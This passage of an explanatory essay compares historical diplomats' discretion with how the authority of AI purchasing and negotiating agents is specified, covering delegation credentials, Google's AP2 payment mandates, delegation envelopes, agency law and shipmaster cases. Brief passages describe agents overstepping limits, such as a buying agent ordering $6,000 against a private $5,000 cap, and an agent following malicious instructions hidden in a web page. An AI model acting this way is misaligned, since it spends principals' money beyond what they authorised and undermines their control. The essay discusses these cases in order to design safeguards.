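As foreign minister, Molotov needed no full powers and had more formal authority than any ambassador, but he used almost none of it.

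### Nitze's walk in the woods

In 1982 Paul Nitze led the American delegation at talks in Geneva on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe. According to Time, he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, had met twice a week for more than eight months before their last informal meeting of the summer, on 16 July. At that meeting, later known as the walk in the woods, Nitze suggested that the United States and its allies limit their land-based cruise missiles and give up the Pershing II ballistic missile in exchange for sharp cuts in the Soviet Union's SS-20 missiles.

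*A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, says that Nitze had exceeded his authority. According to ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), Nitze and his Soviet counterpart had outlined concessions for President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to discuss later that year. Both governments rejected the plan. Edward Rowny, who led the American side in separate talks on long-range weapons, recalled in his *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow refused first, to his great relief. He believed giving up the Pershing IIs would have prevented a satisfactory agreement.

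Later events partly support Rowny. The two countries eventually agreed to eliminate the whole class of missiles. ADST attributes this partly to Moscow's wish to be rid of the Pershing IIs, but also to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, which nobody could have counted on in 1982.

Nitze kept his job, whereas Britain recalled Erskine in 1809 for promising too much. One likely reason is that Nitze had signed nothing, so Reagan lost little by rejecting his idea. Nitze could have asked Washington first, but Washington would probably have refused. If it had approved, the idea would have become an official American offer, and the Soviets could have used it as the starting point for further demands.

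The private walk caused trouble the following year. In November 1983 Kvitsinsky telephoned Nitze at home late one Saturday night and met him the next day in Geneva's Botanic Garden. This time he said he was "under instructions", and that Moscow would accept if the Americans proposed cutting 572 missiles on each side, which would leave the Americans with none.

Nitze passed the message on and urged Washington to tell its allies that the idea came from the Soviets. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, he feared that the allies would otherwise think it was another of his own schemes and, when Reagan refused, conclude that Washington had disavowed its negotiator. His instructions to reject the idea arrived three days after the meeting. Nitze was obeying orders in 1983, but because he had improvised once before, other governments could no longer be sure whether an idea was his or Washington's.

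### From telex to text message

Secure telephones let a minister settle a point while the other side waits, and air travel lets the minister take over the talks in person. The change is easiest to follow in the European Union, whose members often issue joint declarations on foreign policy. Bicchi (2025), in *Practices of ‘Posthuman Diplomacy’ in the Digital Age*, uses internal papers and interviews with diplomats to reconstruct how the members agree on the wording.

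From 1973 the foreign ministries exchanged drafts over an encrypted telex network called COREU. An official usually had to walk to a secure room to read or send a message, and each one could take a couple of hours. Under the silence procedure, a draft was adopted if no government objected before a deadline. Agreement took hours or days, which email reduced to minutes or hours. Text messages now arrive within seconds, but diplomats still send the final text through COREU because only COREU has legal value.

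The faster channels also brought in more senior officials. The foreign ministries' political directors had no access point on COREU, but they now bargain over wording in a group on the messaging app Signal. Bicchi finds that this has made it harder to tell who is responsible for what, partly because officials often treat text messages as personal and don't archive them. She also thinks the declarations have lost some of their significance, though she attributes this partly to politics.

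Some envoys welcomed closer guidance. Around 2006 a small European country began giving all its ambassadors access to the briefing notes its officials wrote for the minister's trips. The ambassadors were delighted, because they could repeat the minister's position instead of guessing it. The system collapsed around 2009, when one technology company blocked another's access to its cloud services.

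### Why the duke might believe the envoy

When a minister can telephone the other government, an ambassador who only repeats the minister's position seems hard to justify. The political scientist David Lindsey argues in *Delegated Diplomacy* (2023) that the main difficulty between governments is credibility, because a government may receive a message easily and still not believe it. His solution is an envoy who is more sympathetic to the host country than the envoy's own government is.

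Suppose the duke fears that the ruler wants his port as a base for attacking him. Selling it leaves him 10 better off if she is peaceful and 40 worse off if she plans to attack. He puts the chance of an attack at 30%, so he would lose 5 on average by selling, and he refuses. The ruler can telephone to promise peace, but she would make the same promise if she were planning an attack, and so would an envoy who cares only about her interests.

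Now suppose the envoy has lived at the duke's court for years and weighs the duke's losses at 0.6 times the ruler's gains. If the ruler is planning an attack, the port is worth 20 to her. If the envoy lied, she would gain 20 and the duke would lose 40, which the envoy counts as 24, so he won't lie. If the duke knows this, he can believe the envoy when he says the ruler is peaceful, and the duke sells.

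Too much sympathy would ruin the arrangement. In bargaining over the price, every unit the duke gains costs the ruler one. An envoy who weights the duke's gains at 0.6 still wants a low price, but one who weights them at 1.2 would rather give the ruler's money away. In this example, the envoy is useful to the ruler only if the weight is between 0.5 and 1. Elizabeth Saunders, another political scientist, similarly writes of a "Goldilocks" level of sympathy in an endorsement on the publisher's page for the book.

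The envoy also needs some discretion. If he has to repeat whatever the ruler tells him, as Molotov did, his sympathy can't make her promise more believable.

In Lindsey's mathematical model, the host tells a sympathetic envoy things it would not tell his government, which makes cooperation more likely. Spokojny, a former American diplomat who reviewed the book, describes its example of Walter Hines Page, the American ambassador in London during the First World War. British officials trusted Page more than they trusted President Wilson, and they confided in him because they expected him to use what he learned with discretion.

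The drawback of this trust is that the principal does not hear everything. David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington, was so close to President Kennedy that he regularly kept vital information from his own government during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The evidence that sympathetic envoys get better results is thin. Lindsey collected profiles of foreign diplomats from declassified American records and found that leaders were much more likely to send envoys to countries the envoys sympathised with. As Spokojny points out, this pattern can't show whether those envoys did better than others would have. The records also sort diplomats into pro-Western and pro-Communist, which hides differences within each group. Lindsey's main example of failure, James Gerard in wartime Berlin, depends on guessing what a more trusted ambassador could have achieved.

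Spokojny also objects that the book treats envoys as useful only for communicating with the host. Envoys also report home and contribute to policy, and for that work a government might prefer someone who shares its views. He wonders why diplomats would risk their careers by showing sympathies their leaders don't share, and whether they might adjust the sympathies they show to advance their careers. This is a serious problem for the theory, because a duke who suspects that the envoy's affection is an act has no more reason to believe him than to believe the ruler. The ruler could also hide the planned attack from her envoy, who would then mislead the duke without knowing it.

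### Localitis

Foreign ministries have traditionally treated an envoy's sympathy for the host country as a danger. Diplomats call it localitis, or clientitis, when a colleague comes to care more about the host country's interests than his own government's. Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, give several reasons for this. Governments may choose people who already like the country, and years of dealing with its officials can convince an envoy that the relationship is uniquely important.

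Envoys also have a career incentive to reach an agreement with the host government, since they can cite it in their annual review. One American officer recalled that a tax treaty was the project that got her promoted in India. An embassy will therefore often concede more to finish a deal than its government would, and the government may be more willing to let the talks fail.

A former officer in New Delhi said the American ambassadors to India and Pakistan sent Washington very different accounts of South Asia, each apparently determined to demolish the other's arguments. Visa decisions provide some more systematic evidence. Lindsey, cited by Malis and Thrall, found that diplomats living in a country granted visas to its citizens more readily than visa officers based elsewhere.

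According to Bicchi, diplomats typically spend three to four years in a country, partly so that they don't "go native". Jacobs notes that the Continental Congress had already limited American diplomats to three years abroad because it thought a longer stay would endanger their integrity.

### What an ambassador's departure costs

Rotation also has a drawback, and the American timetable makes it possible to estimate. In *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, Malis (2021) studied what happened to American relations with a country when the US ambassador there changed. His data cover disputes from 1960 to 2010 and exports from 1960 to 2014. He counted a year as a turnover year if the post was vacant for any part of it, and the typical vacancy lasted about 100 days.

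A simple comparison could mislead, because Washington might withdraw an ambassador when it expects a dispute, or keep one in place for the same reason. Malis therefore estimated the effects using only the turnovers that were predictable from the three-year rotation. An ambassador who arrived in 2001, for example, was likely to leave around 2004, whatever was happening between the two countries. An arrival raised the chance of a turnover three years later by about 25 percentage points.

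He found that a turnover raised the risk of a militarised dispute between the two countries that year by 2.2 percentage points and cut American exports to the country by about 10%. (In a militarised dispute, a state threatens, displays or uses force short of war.) Ordinary regression gave smaller figures, 0.9 points and 2.3%. He found no effect when he repeated the test on the years just before and just after the scheduled turnover, so a slower change in relations is unlikely to explain the results.

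The sizes of these effects are much less certain. The margin of error runs from almost zero to more than 4 percentage points for disputes, and from about 2% to 17% for exports. The average risk of a dispute in any year was only about 1.4%, so an increase of 2.2 points is surprisingly large. The estimate also applies only to posts that kept to the timetable, which may be in countries where the ambassador matters more.

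When an ambassador leaves, American law gives the acting head of the embassy the same authority. Malis argues that acting officials are more reluctant to use it and have less influence in Washington, so the host government has less reason to rely on their promises. A new ambassador also needs time to learn the job. If he is right, much of an envoy's value comes from willingness to act, influence at home and experience, which full powers cannot confer.

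He illustrates this with a dispute over salmon. In 1994 Canada threatened to obstruct American shipping because American boats were still depleting salmon stocks while the two countries negotiated. The American ambassador, James Blanchard, persuaded the White House to cap the catch, and the talks went on. Blanchard left in the spring of 1996, and the post stayed vacant into the following year. In May 1997 the Canadian coast guard began seizing American fishing boats.

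Three of the four militarised disputes between the two countries from 1979 to 1997 coincided with a change of ambassador. This is weak evidence of a link, because about 43% of the years in the whole study were turnover years. At that rate, at least three of four disputes would fall in turnover years by chance about one time in five.

These results show that it matters who runs an embassy, but they don't measure the value of discretion separately. An ambassador may prevent a dispute by using her own judgement or by persuading her superiors to act, as Blanchard did.

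### When the president is busy

Governments can call their envoys at any moment, but somebody at home has to study the question first, and officials have limited attention. One American ambassador recalled that his last instruction before leaving for Bolivia was that senior officials hoped they wouldn't have to think much about the country. Salisbury was silent towards Satow in the 1890s for the same reason, and people who supervise AI delegates will have limited attention too.

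Malis and Thrall tested whether embassies do more when their leaders are distracted, using more than 5,000 executive agreements that the United States signed with individual countries between 1989 and 2016. Such agreements, which bypass the Senate, make up about 95% of American international commitments. Most deal with routine matters such as military supplies, aviation or taxes. In a sample of 1,393, embassy staff had signed 48%.

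Malis and Thrall treated presidents' re-election campaigns, in the second half of 1992, 1996, 2004 and 2012, as times when the White House was busy. Earlier research on presidential diaries had found that presidents spend much less time on foreign policy in the six months before they stand for re-election.

Large embassies differ from small ones in many ways, and they tend to be in richer countries that trade more with the United States. The test is therefore whether the gap in agreements signed between large and small embassies widens during re-election periods, not simply whether large embassies sign more. This works as long as nothing else widens the gap at those times.

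The average country signed 0.52 agreements with the United States per half-year. The table shows how much the gap during re-election periods increases with a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much embassies vary.

| Feature of the embassy | One standard deviation | Extra agreements per half-year in re-election periods |
|---|---|---|
| Number of senior officers and specialists | About 7 people | 0.17 to 0.20 |
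| Average length of service as a diplomat | 3.6 years | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| Average experience in the region | 1.25 years | About 0.08 |
| Average time in the current post | n/a | No clear effect |

An embassy with seven more officers therefore gained about 0.18 agreements, about a third of the average. Malis and Thrall express this gain as 18 percentage points. They also studied attachés, specialists whom other government departments send to embassies. During re-election periods, having an attaché for a subject such as aviation or health raised the chance of an agreement on it by a further 1 to 1.3 percentage points, from an average of about 4.5%.

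The lack of an effect for time in post fits poorly with Lindsey's theory, since an envoy presumably needs time to win the host's trust. But the measure is an average across the embassy's whole leadership, and most tours last only two or three years, so it may miss the influence of one trusted ambassador.

Malis and Thrall tested two other reasons a president might want agreements before an election. The first is that agreements win votes. If so, the increase should show up in economic agreements, which benefit particular industries, but it came entirely from other kinds. The public also hardly hears about most of these agreements, and researchers had to sue the State Department to get the records.

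The second is that a president who might lose wants to complete agreements before a successor can abandon them. That motive should be stronger when the president is certain to leave after two terms, but embassy size had no such effect in those elections. However, this comparison rests on only two elections of each kind because staff records for the second half of 2000 are missing.

The main estimate, 0.18 extra agreements for embassy size, is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about 0.01 to 0.34, and the study includes only four re-election campaigns. I would put more weight on the pattern across the different measures than on this one figure.

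The embassies were never entirely free, even during campaigns, because any department that wants to negotiate an agreement must get authorisation from the secretary of state or someone the secretary designates. They could probably choose which agreements to propose and how hard to push for them. The study also counts agreements but does not measure their quality. Since diplomats gain from signing, an attentive president might have turned down some of the extra agreements.

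Two diplomats' recollections show how embassies can gain and lose this freedom. Paul Gardner thought American policy in Indonesia in the early 1970s turned out well because the White House was preoccupied with Vietnam, which let the embassy pay more attention to local conditions. In Algeria in the late 1960s, Michael Ely could never get clear instructions, so he negotiated a $28 million commodities agreement on his own initiative. Just before the signing, a dispute over the seizure of an American's farm drew political attention to Algeria, and the agreement never took effect.

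## How the authority of AI delegates is written in 2025 and 2026

An American embassy needs authorisation from Washington before it negotiates even a routine agreement. An AI delegate that buys concert tickets also needs authorisation, and the ticket seller needs a way to check it. Since 2025, researchers and payment companies have been designing records for this purpose, and several of these records look a lot like an envoy's papers.

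Software made contracts long before language models could negotiate. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model commercial laws, notes that automated contracting is already common in consumer sales and financial trading. Newer agents start from a request in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini Agent Mode as examples of products that act for a user without asking for approval at each step.

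Haggling between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent seems less established. In October 2026, *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) still described two agents settling the price of a second-hand bicycle as something that might happen soon.

### Credentials for an agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a delegation credential, a digitally signed file that an agent shows to a website or another agent. The recipient can use it to check that the agent is an AI, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what it is about to do. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols for logging in and for granting access, such as letting an app read one's calendar.

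A user can also write limits into the prompt, the text that sets the agent's task. But an airline can't see the prompt, and the agent may misread it or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. South and colleagues therefore want the other side to know the agent's limits. They imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it a video assessment. The agent can't process video, so it diagnoses the patient from the text alone. If the credential had listed this weakness, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

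Disclosing a limit of that kind does no harm, but disclosing a price limit can. South and colleagues also suggest that agents buy flights through booking services that store the user's card and enforce a spending limit. A booking service that also sets the fare would then know the most that the user is willing to pay.

### Google's payment mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

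The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses the word "mandate" for a single signed record, not for everything the agent may do. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate how the user pays for it. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one finished purchase.

If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the user signs the closed mandates. If the user wants to leave the agent to it, the purchase goes as follows:

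1. The agent tells the user what it thinks it should buy and drafts the open mandates.
2. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and signs them after a fingerprint check or something similar.
3. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout and sends the payment records to the credential provider, the firm that supplies the means of payment.
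5. If the purchase fits the user's conditions, the provider issues a payment token. The agent passes this to the merchant with the Checkout Mandates, and the merchant checks the goods against the conditions.

The specification requires ordinary, predictable code for all these checks, because it treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

The permission can be very narrow. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user allows the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers, women's size 9, from one merchant within an hour. Nineteen seconds later, the agent signs for a pair at $199. Madison's envoys, by contrast, had a draft treaty with several fallback positions and could not ask about any of them.

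The agent drafts the mandates that authorise it, as if an envoy wrote his own full powers and took them to the ruler to sign. The trusted surface stops the agent from changing the text after the user has seen it, but it can't ensure that the user reads the text carefully, and a person who has approved fifty correct drafts will probably skim the next one.

### A limit the seller doesn't see

AP2 does have a good solution to the ruler's problem in the port example, where she must either show the duke her limit or trust her envoy to keep to it. It is as if she could give the limit of 100 to a banker, and the duke accepted payment only through that banker. The envoy could not complete a purchase at 120, and the duke would never see the limit.

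The credential provider does the banker's job. The user's budget belongs in the open Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. The merchant gets the Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and the permitted sellers, and the agent must disclose only the conditions in it that the merchant needs to check. A shop selling blue shoes doesn't have to learn that the buyer would also have accepted red ones, or that a rival shop was also permitted.

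The provider also checks the budget before the merchant receives the closed Checkout Mandate, so if an agent agrees to pay too much, the purchase should fail before the merchant has any signed approval to rely on.

The separation isn't complete. AP2 allows a merchant to act as its own payment processor, or even as the credential provider, and in either role it might see the budget. A merchant can also estimate the limit from failed sales. If an agent agrees to 120, the sale fails, and the agent then returns and completes it at 100, the limit is probably between the two.

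A bigger restriction is that code must be able to check the condition. In an example from AP2's documentation, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, close to the main stage. A program can easily compare a price with $1,000, but it can't check "close to the main stage" unless somebody turns that into a list of seats. If the merchant can't tell whether its goods meet the conditions, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

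### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, try to cover more than payments. They define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action belongs to the set only if it passes four tests:

- It fits the task that the user set.
- It rests on sources that the agent may use.
- It follows a permitted procedure.
- It falls within the authority that the institution gave the agent.

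In their notation, $D = \{a : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}$, where $a$ is an action, the four Greek letters stand for the tests in the order above, and $\land$ means "and". An action that fails any one test is therefore outside the envelope, even if it passes the other three.

Their example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use the current travel policy and airline prices less than 15 minutes old. Three actions show how the limits work:

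- **Inside:** the agent finds a domestic flight in the same cabin for 120 more. It may hold the fare and draft a message to the traveller.
- **At the edge:** the only suitable flight costs 195 more. The agent should ask.
- **Outside:** the new meeting is abroad. The agent must not change the itinerary without approval.

The middle case shows a weakness in the written rule. The rule allows an increase of 195 because it is below 200, but does not define how close to the limit counts as the edge.

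A second version of the formula partly fixes this. The agent estimates the probability that an action passes all four tests, and the required probability rises with the harm a mistake could do. Suppose a fare hold requires 90%. An agent that is 97% sure of each test, with independent chances of error, is about 89% sure of all four ($0.97^4 \approx 0.885$), so it should ask before holding the fare. The result depends on how well the agent judges its own certainty. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

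Armesto and Kolb also note that a series of permitted steps can produce a forbidden result. A company might let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but never draft and approve the same one. The envelope therefore needs rules for whole sequences of actions. Their paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no trials, so it's unclear how often real agents would misjudge whether an action is permitted.

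### How the new records compare with an envoy's papers

| Envoy's device | Closest equivalent for an AI delegate | Who checks it | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Delegation credential (South and colleagues) | The website or the other agent | It can also list what the agent does badly |
| Full powers | Open Checkout Mandate (AP2) | The merchant | It can name a single product and expire within an hour |
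| Instructions | Budget in the open Payment Mandate (AP2), and the prompt | The credential provider checks the budget, and nobody outside checks the prompt | A third party can block a payment that breaks the limit |
| Referral home | A question at the edge of the envelope (Armesto and Kolb) | The principal | In AP2, the merchant can also insist on it |
| Ratification | The user's signature on a finished checkout (AP2) | The merchant and the payment firms | The user sees the whole bargain before anyone signs for the buyer |

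An envoy's instructions came from his principal, but an agent also brings habits from its developer's training, and the row on instructions does not show these. Anthropic trains its model Claude using *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. Unlike secret instructions, the document is public, so the counterpart can read it too. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

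### A valid purchase can still be a bad one

Suppose the user allows up to $200 for the gold trainers and names two shops. One charges $199 and the other $150, and the agent buys the $199 pair. Both mandates are valid and every check succeeds, but the user has paid $49 more than necessary. In a dispute, the records can show what the user approved and what each firm saw, but not whether the agent compared prices or tried to bargain.

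The ruler had the same trouble with an envoy who followed his instructions but paid 100 for a port that the duke would have sold for 75. She could at least read his reports and question him when he came home. AP2's specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants or the details of how disputes are settled.

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation more broadly than permission. Their definition covers a series of decisions about who does a task, and it includes responsibility, accountability, clear limits, clear intent and ways to establish trust. They recommend more caution with tasks whose results are hard to check or undo. A negotiated contract can be hard to check because the user seldom learns what the other side would have accepted, and hard to undo because the user may be unable to cancel it.

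They also worry that agents will carry out any order that doesn't break an explicit rule. When agents pass a task down a chain, a small misunderstanding can travel with it. They want agents to stop and question a request that is permitted but ambiguous, much as a good ambassador might query a strange telegram. AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

Some of the missing standards may come from the law on human representatives. Loyal Agent Evals, a framework for testing AI agents, starts from fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally in the principal's interest. Its April 2026 tests used 40 consumer and 7 business scenarios.

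According to Loupia, before Anthropic sends its own agents into this kind of bargaining, it is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Lawyers are a sensible choice because they owe loyalty to one side but must still deal honestly with the other. Their professional rules also reserve some decisions for the client, such as whether to accept a settlement.

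### When an agent breaks a limit the other side couldn't see

Many contracts don't go through a payment system that can block them. Suppose a firm tells its suppliers that an AI agent buys its paper, but forbids the agent in a private prompt from placing any order above $5,000. The agent then orders $6,000 of paper.

If the agent were a human employee, the common law of agency would probably make the firm pay. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal must honour an unauthorised act if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. The supplier knew that the agent ordered paper and had no reason to suspect a $5,000 limit. The firm could have protected itself by announcing the limit, much as states can under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention.

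An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it; the other party's belief has to come from something the principal did. If a firm's paper-buying agent tells a landlord that it can also sign a ten-year lease, the landlord should ask the firm. A signed credential helps both sides because it is the principal's own statement. But a credential with the words "may order paper" and no maximum could leave the firm worse off than a vague announcement would, since the supplier can point to the exact words.

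Lawyers disagree about whether these rules fit software. Some treat software as a tool, so its order is the firm's own act, as if the firm had sent a letter. The secret limit then matters even less, because there is no separate agent who could exceed it. Others would apply agency law by analogy and ask what the supplier could reasonably believe about the software's authority. The two views give the same result for the paper order but differ on the lease, which might be attributed to the firm under a strict tool theory but probably not under agency law.

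UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The law has legal force only where a state enacts it. Its guide describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, a system's action is attributed in the way the parties have agreed. If they have no such agreement, it is attributed to the person who used the system to carry out the action. That person can't avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

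Article 7 leaves the consequences of attribution, including who owes what, to other law. According to the guide, the article isn't meant to displace agency law, because the person using the system may be acting for someone else.

Article 8 comes closest to disavowal. It stops the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. A state can adopt the rest of the law without this article.

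Suppose a buyer secretly tells an agent to pay no more than $400 for a bicycle worth about that much. If the agent agrees to $450, the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the buyer should expect to pay. If it agrees to $4,500, the seller should realise there has been a mistake. The buyer must still meet the first condition, which may be harder than it looks, because the guide calls unpredictability a distinguishing feature of AI systems. A seller could argue that anyone who lets an AI system bargain should expect the occasional absurd offer.

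Loyal Agent Evals treats section 10(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, as a minimum protection that a contract can't waive. The section can release a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave no chance to correct it, but it doesn't help someone whose own agent makes the mistake.

Firms that often trade with each other can settle these questions in advance by agreeing on rules that replace both the default in Article 7 and the protection in Article 8. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard clauses for this purpose, being developed with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

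### Advisors, coaches and delegates

All these records assume that a principal wants to hand over the decision. Zhu and colleagues tested how people use an AI negotiator when they can choose how much to rely on it. They put 243 people into 81 groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player had private values for the colours and could offer, for example, seven red chips for three green ones. Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

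- An advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A delegate chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all three. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn, and about a third never let the delegate make an offer.

Groups with access to the delegate did best. They achieved about 8 percentage points more of the largest possible joint gain than groups without AI, which had achieved about 54% in an earlier study. The coach added 3 points and the advisor less than 1. The delegate's result is suggestive at best, because its *p*-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for three comparisons. Yet when the researchers asked which kind of help people would want in another game, 44% chose the advisor and 19% the delegate.

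Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter", meaning that people with the advisor or the coach changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious trades. That can't be the whole explanation, because the AI-assisted offers that other players accepted were about as numerous and as valuable in the advisor games as in the delegate games. The larger difference was in offers people made without help, which produced an average joint gain of 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the advisor games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' offers improved the trading for everyone, but the experiment doesn't establish how.

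The game also left out the hardest part of giving instructions, which is explaining to an agent what one wants, because the experimenters fixed what every chip was worth to each player.

The time limit may also have given the delegate an advantage over the advisor. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. Players with an advisor then had to read the suggestion and decide in the remaining time, whereas those with a delegate had nothing more to do.

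## Does the speed of AI negotiators revive the case for broad powers?

Rulers gave envoys broad powers because an answer from home came too late to be useful. Whether it came too late depended on the pace of the talks as well as the speed of the post. Suppose the ruler's envoy meets the duke every three days. A letter home and the reply take 900 hours, a little over five weeks, so the envoy has about a dozen meetings before he gets his answer. By telegraph, the answer takes ten hours and arrives before the next meeting. The telegraph shortened the wait but barely changed the pace of the talks.

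If two AI delegates exchange an offer every five seconds and a person takes two hours to answer a question, the delegates could make 1,440 offers before the answer arrives, compared with the envoy's dozen meetings. So it seems that principals should give AI delegates broad powers, as they gave their representatives before the telegraph.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison between envoys and AI negotiators, so it is an inference from the history. The nearest argument, in the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, is about armed conflict, where machines may act faster than people can judge. But developers face the practical question. Anthropic is weighing how often a negotiating agent should check back with its user, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

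The speed of AI negotiators is a weaker argument for broad powers than it looks, because the number of rounds that pass during a wait doesn't measure how much the principal loses by waiting.

### When a question is worth asking

A delegate should refer a decision to the principal if the loss this prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of asking:

$$q \times p \times L > c \times t + a$$

Here

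- $p$ is the chance that the delegate's decision is wrong;
- $L$ is the loss if it is wrong;
- $q$ is the share of errors that the principal would catch;
- $c$ is the cost of each hour of waiting;
- $t$ is the number of hours until the answer arrives;
- $a$ is the cost of asking, such as the price of a telegram or the principal's time.

Suppose the delegate is wrong one time in ten and the principal catches 80% of errors. Asking then prevents 8% of $L$ on average, so it is worthwhile if $L$ exceeds $(c \times t + a)/0.08$. The table gives this threshold for three ways of asking, assuming each hour of waiting costs 5. All the figures are invented.

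| Way of asking | Hours until the answer | Cost of waiting | Cost of asking | Loss above which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter by ship | 900 | 4,500 | 0 | 56,250 |
| Telegraph | 10 | 50 | 10 | 750 |
| Message from an AI delegate | 2 | 10 | 10 | 250 |

The AI delegate should ask for instructions more often than either envoy, even though it could make 1,440 offers in the two hours it waits for an answer. Most purchases can wait that long, and leaving two programs idle costs almost nothing.

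The AI delegate would warrant as much discretion as the envoy with the ship only if each hour of waiting cost about 2,245 instead of 5. It could cost that much if prices were moving quickly or another buyer were about to take the goods. So the speed of the talks supports broad powers only if it makes waiting more expensive.

### When the offer lapses before the answer

The most obvious way speed can make waiting harmful is through a short deadline. Suppose the seller's agent keeps its offer open for ten minutes and the principal needs two hours to reply. If the delegate asks for instructions, the offer will expire before the principal reads the message. The delegate then has to choose between signing and walking away, and the rule above no longer applies.

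Suppose that a good deal would leave the principal 400 better off than her next best option, and the chance of an error is still 10%. Signing gains her 360 on average from the good outcomes and loses her a tenth of $L$ from the bad ones, so the delegate should sign if $L$ is below 3,600. That limit is far higher than the 250 in the table, and in this case the old argument for broad powers applies again.

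The case for broad powers returns only if the offer is unusually good, as Napoleon's offer of Louisiana was. With an order for printer paper, another seller will usually offer nearly the same terms tomorrow. If the deal at hand is worth only 20 more than that alternative, the delegate should walk away whenever an error could cost more than 180.

The seller also chooses the deadline. If sellers learn that delegates are allowed to agree to more when time is short, they will set short deadlines. A principal can discourage this by ordering her delegate to refuse any large deal that expires before she can answer. She will lose some good deals, but sellers who want her business will have a reason to wait.

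### What judges expected of shipmasters

Nineteenth-century judges had to settle a similar question about the masters of merchant ships. A master was hired to carry the cargo and normally had no authority to sell it or borrow against it. In an emergency far from home, the law allowed him to do either if it was in the owners' interest, but he had to show that he could not have asked the owners first. The telegraph made that much harder to show.

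In May 1876 the ship *Julia Blake*, carrying rosewood from Rio de Janeiro to New York, lost her masts and put in at St Thomas in the Caribbean. Her captain spent about two months on repairs, then borrowed $11,600 against both the ship and the cargo. A telegraph line ran from St Thomas to New York, but he never contacted the Philadelphia firm that owned most of the rosewood. In *The Julia Blake* (1879), the federal circuit court in New York held that he had no authority to pledge the cargo. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 1883.

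The trial judge had relied on an English rule that a master must ask for instructions if he can reasonably expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient with reference to the circumstances of the case". A cable to the shipper in Rio cost about $5.25 in gold a word, the price that had annoyed Seward, but the judge didn't think the expense excused the master from asking. The rosewood was worth about $18,000 and would not spoil, and another ship could have taken it to New York for $1,000 to $1,500.

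This rule depends on how long the wait is relative to the urgency of the business. The master could have signed the loan in a minute, but nobody argued that this made a telegram too slow. By the same reasoning, an AI delegate's ability to close a deal in seconds is not a reason to let it do so without asking.

In *The Bridgewater* (1878), a federal court in Michigan dealt with a schooner that had run aground near the Straits of Mackinac with 36,000 bushels of wheat. The master sent his mate to telegraph for a tug, but apparently not to telegraph the owners. The master then sold much of the wheat, some of it for about ten cents a bushel, though it would have fetched fifty or sixty cents within 25 miles. The judge held that a master could sell only if he had to act before he could reach the owner. He could hardly imagine a case on the Great Lakes that would justify a master selling his ship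 without instructions, because ports were so close and the telegraph so convenient.

Sometimes the owner doesn't answer. In *The Yarkand*, the master cabled the owners, who abandoned the ship to the insurers without replying. The court held that their failure to answer within a reasonable time gave the master no additional authority. An AI delegate could follow the same rule by not treating silence as permission.

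All three cases concern the authority the law assumes when an owner has given no instructions for the emergency. A principal can always grant more, for example by authorizing her delegate in advance to sign any deal below 1,000 if she hasn't answered within ten minutes.

### Ten thousand talks a day

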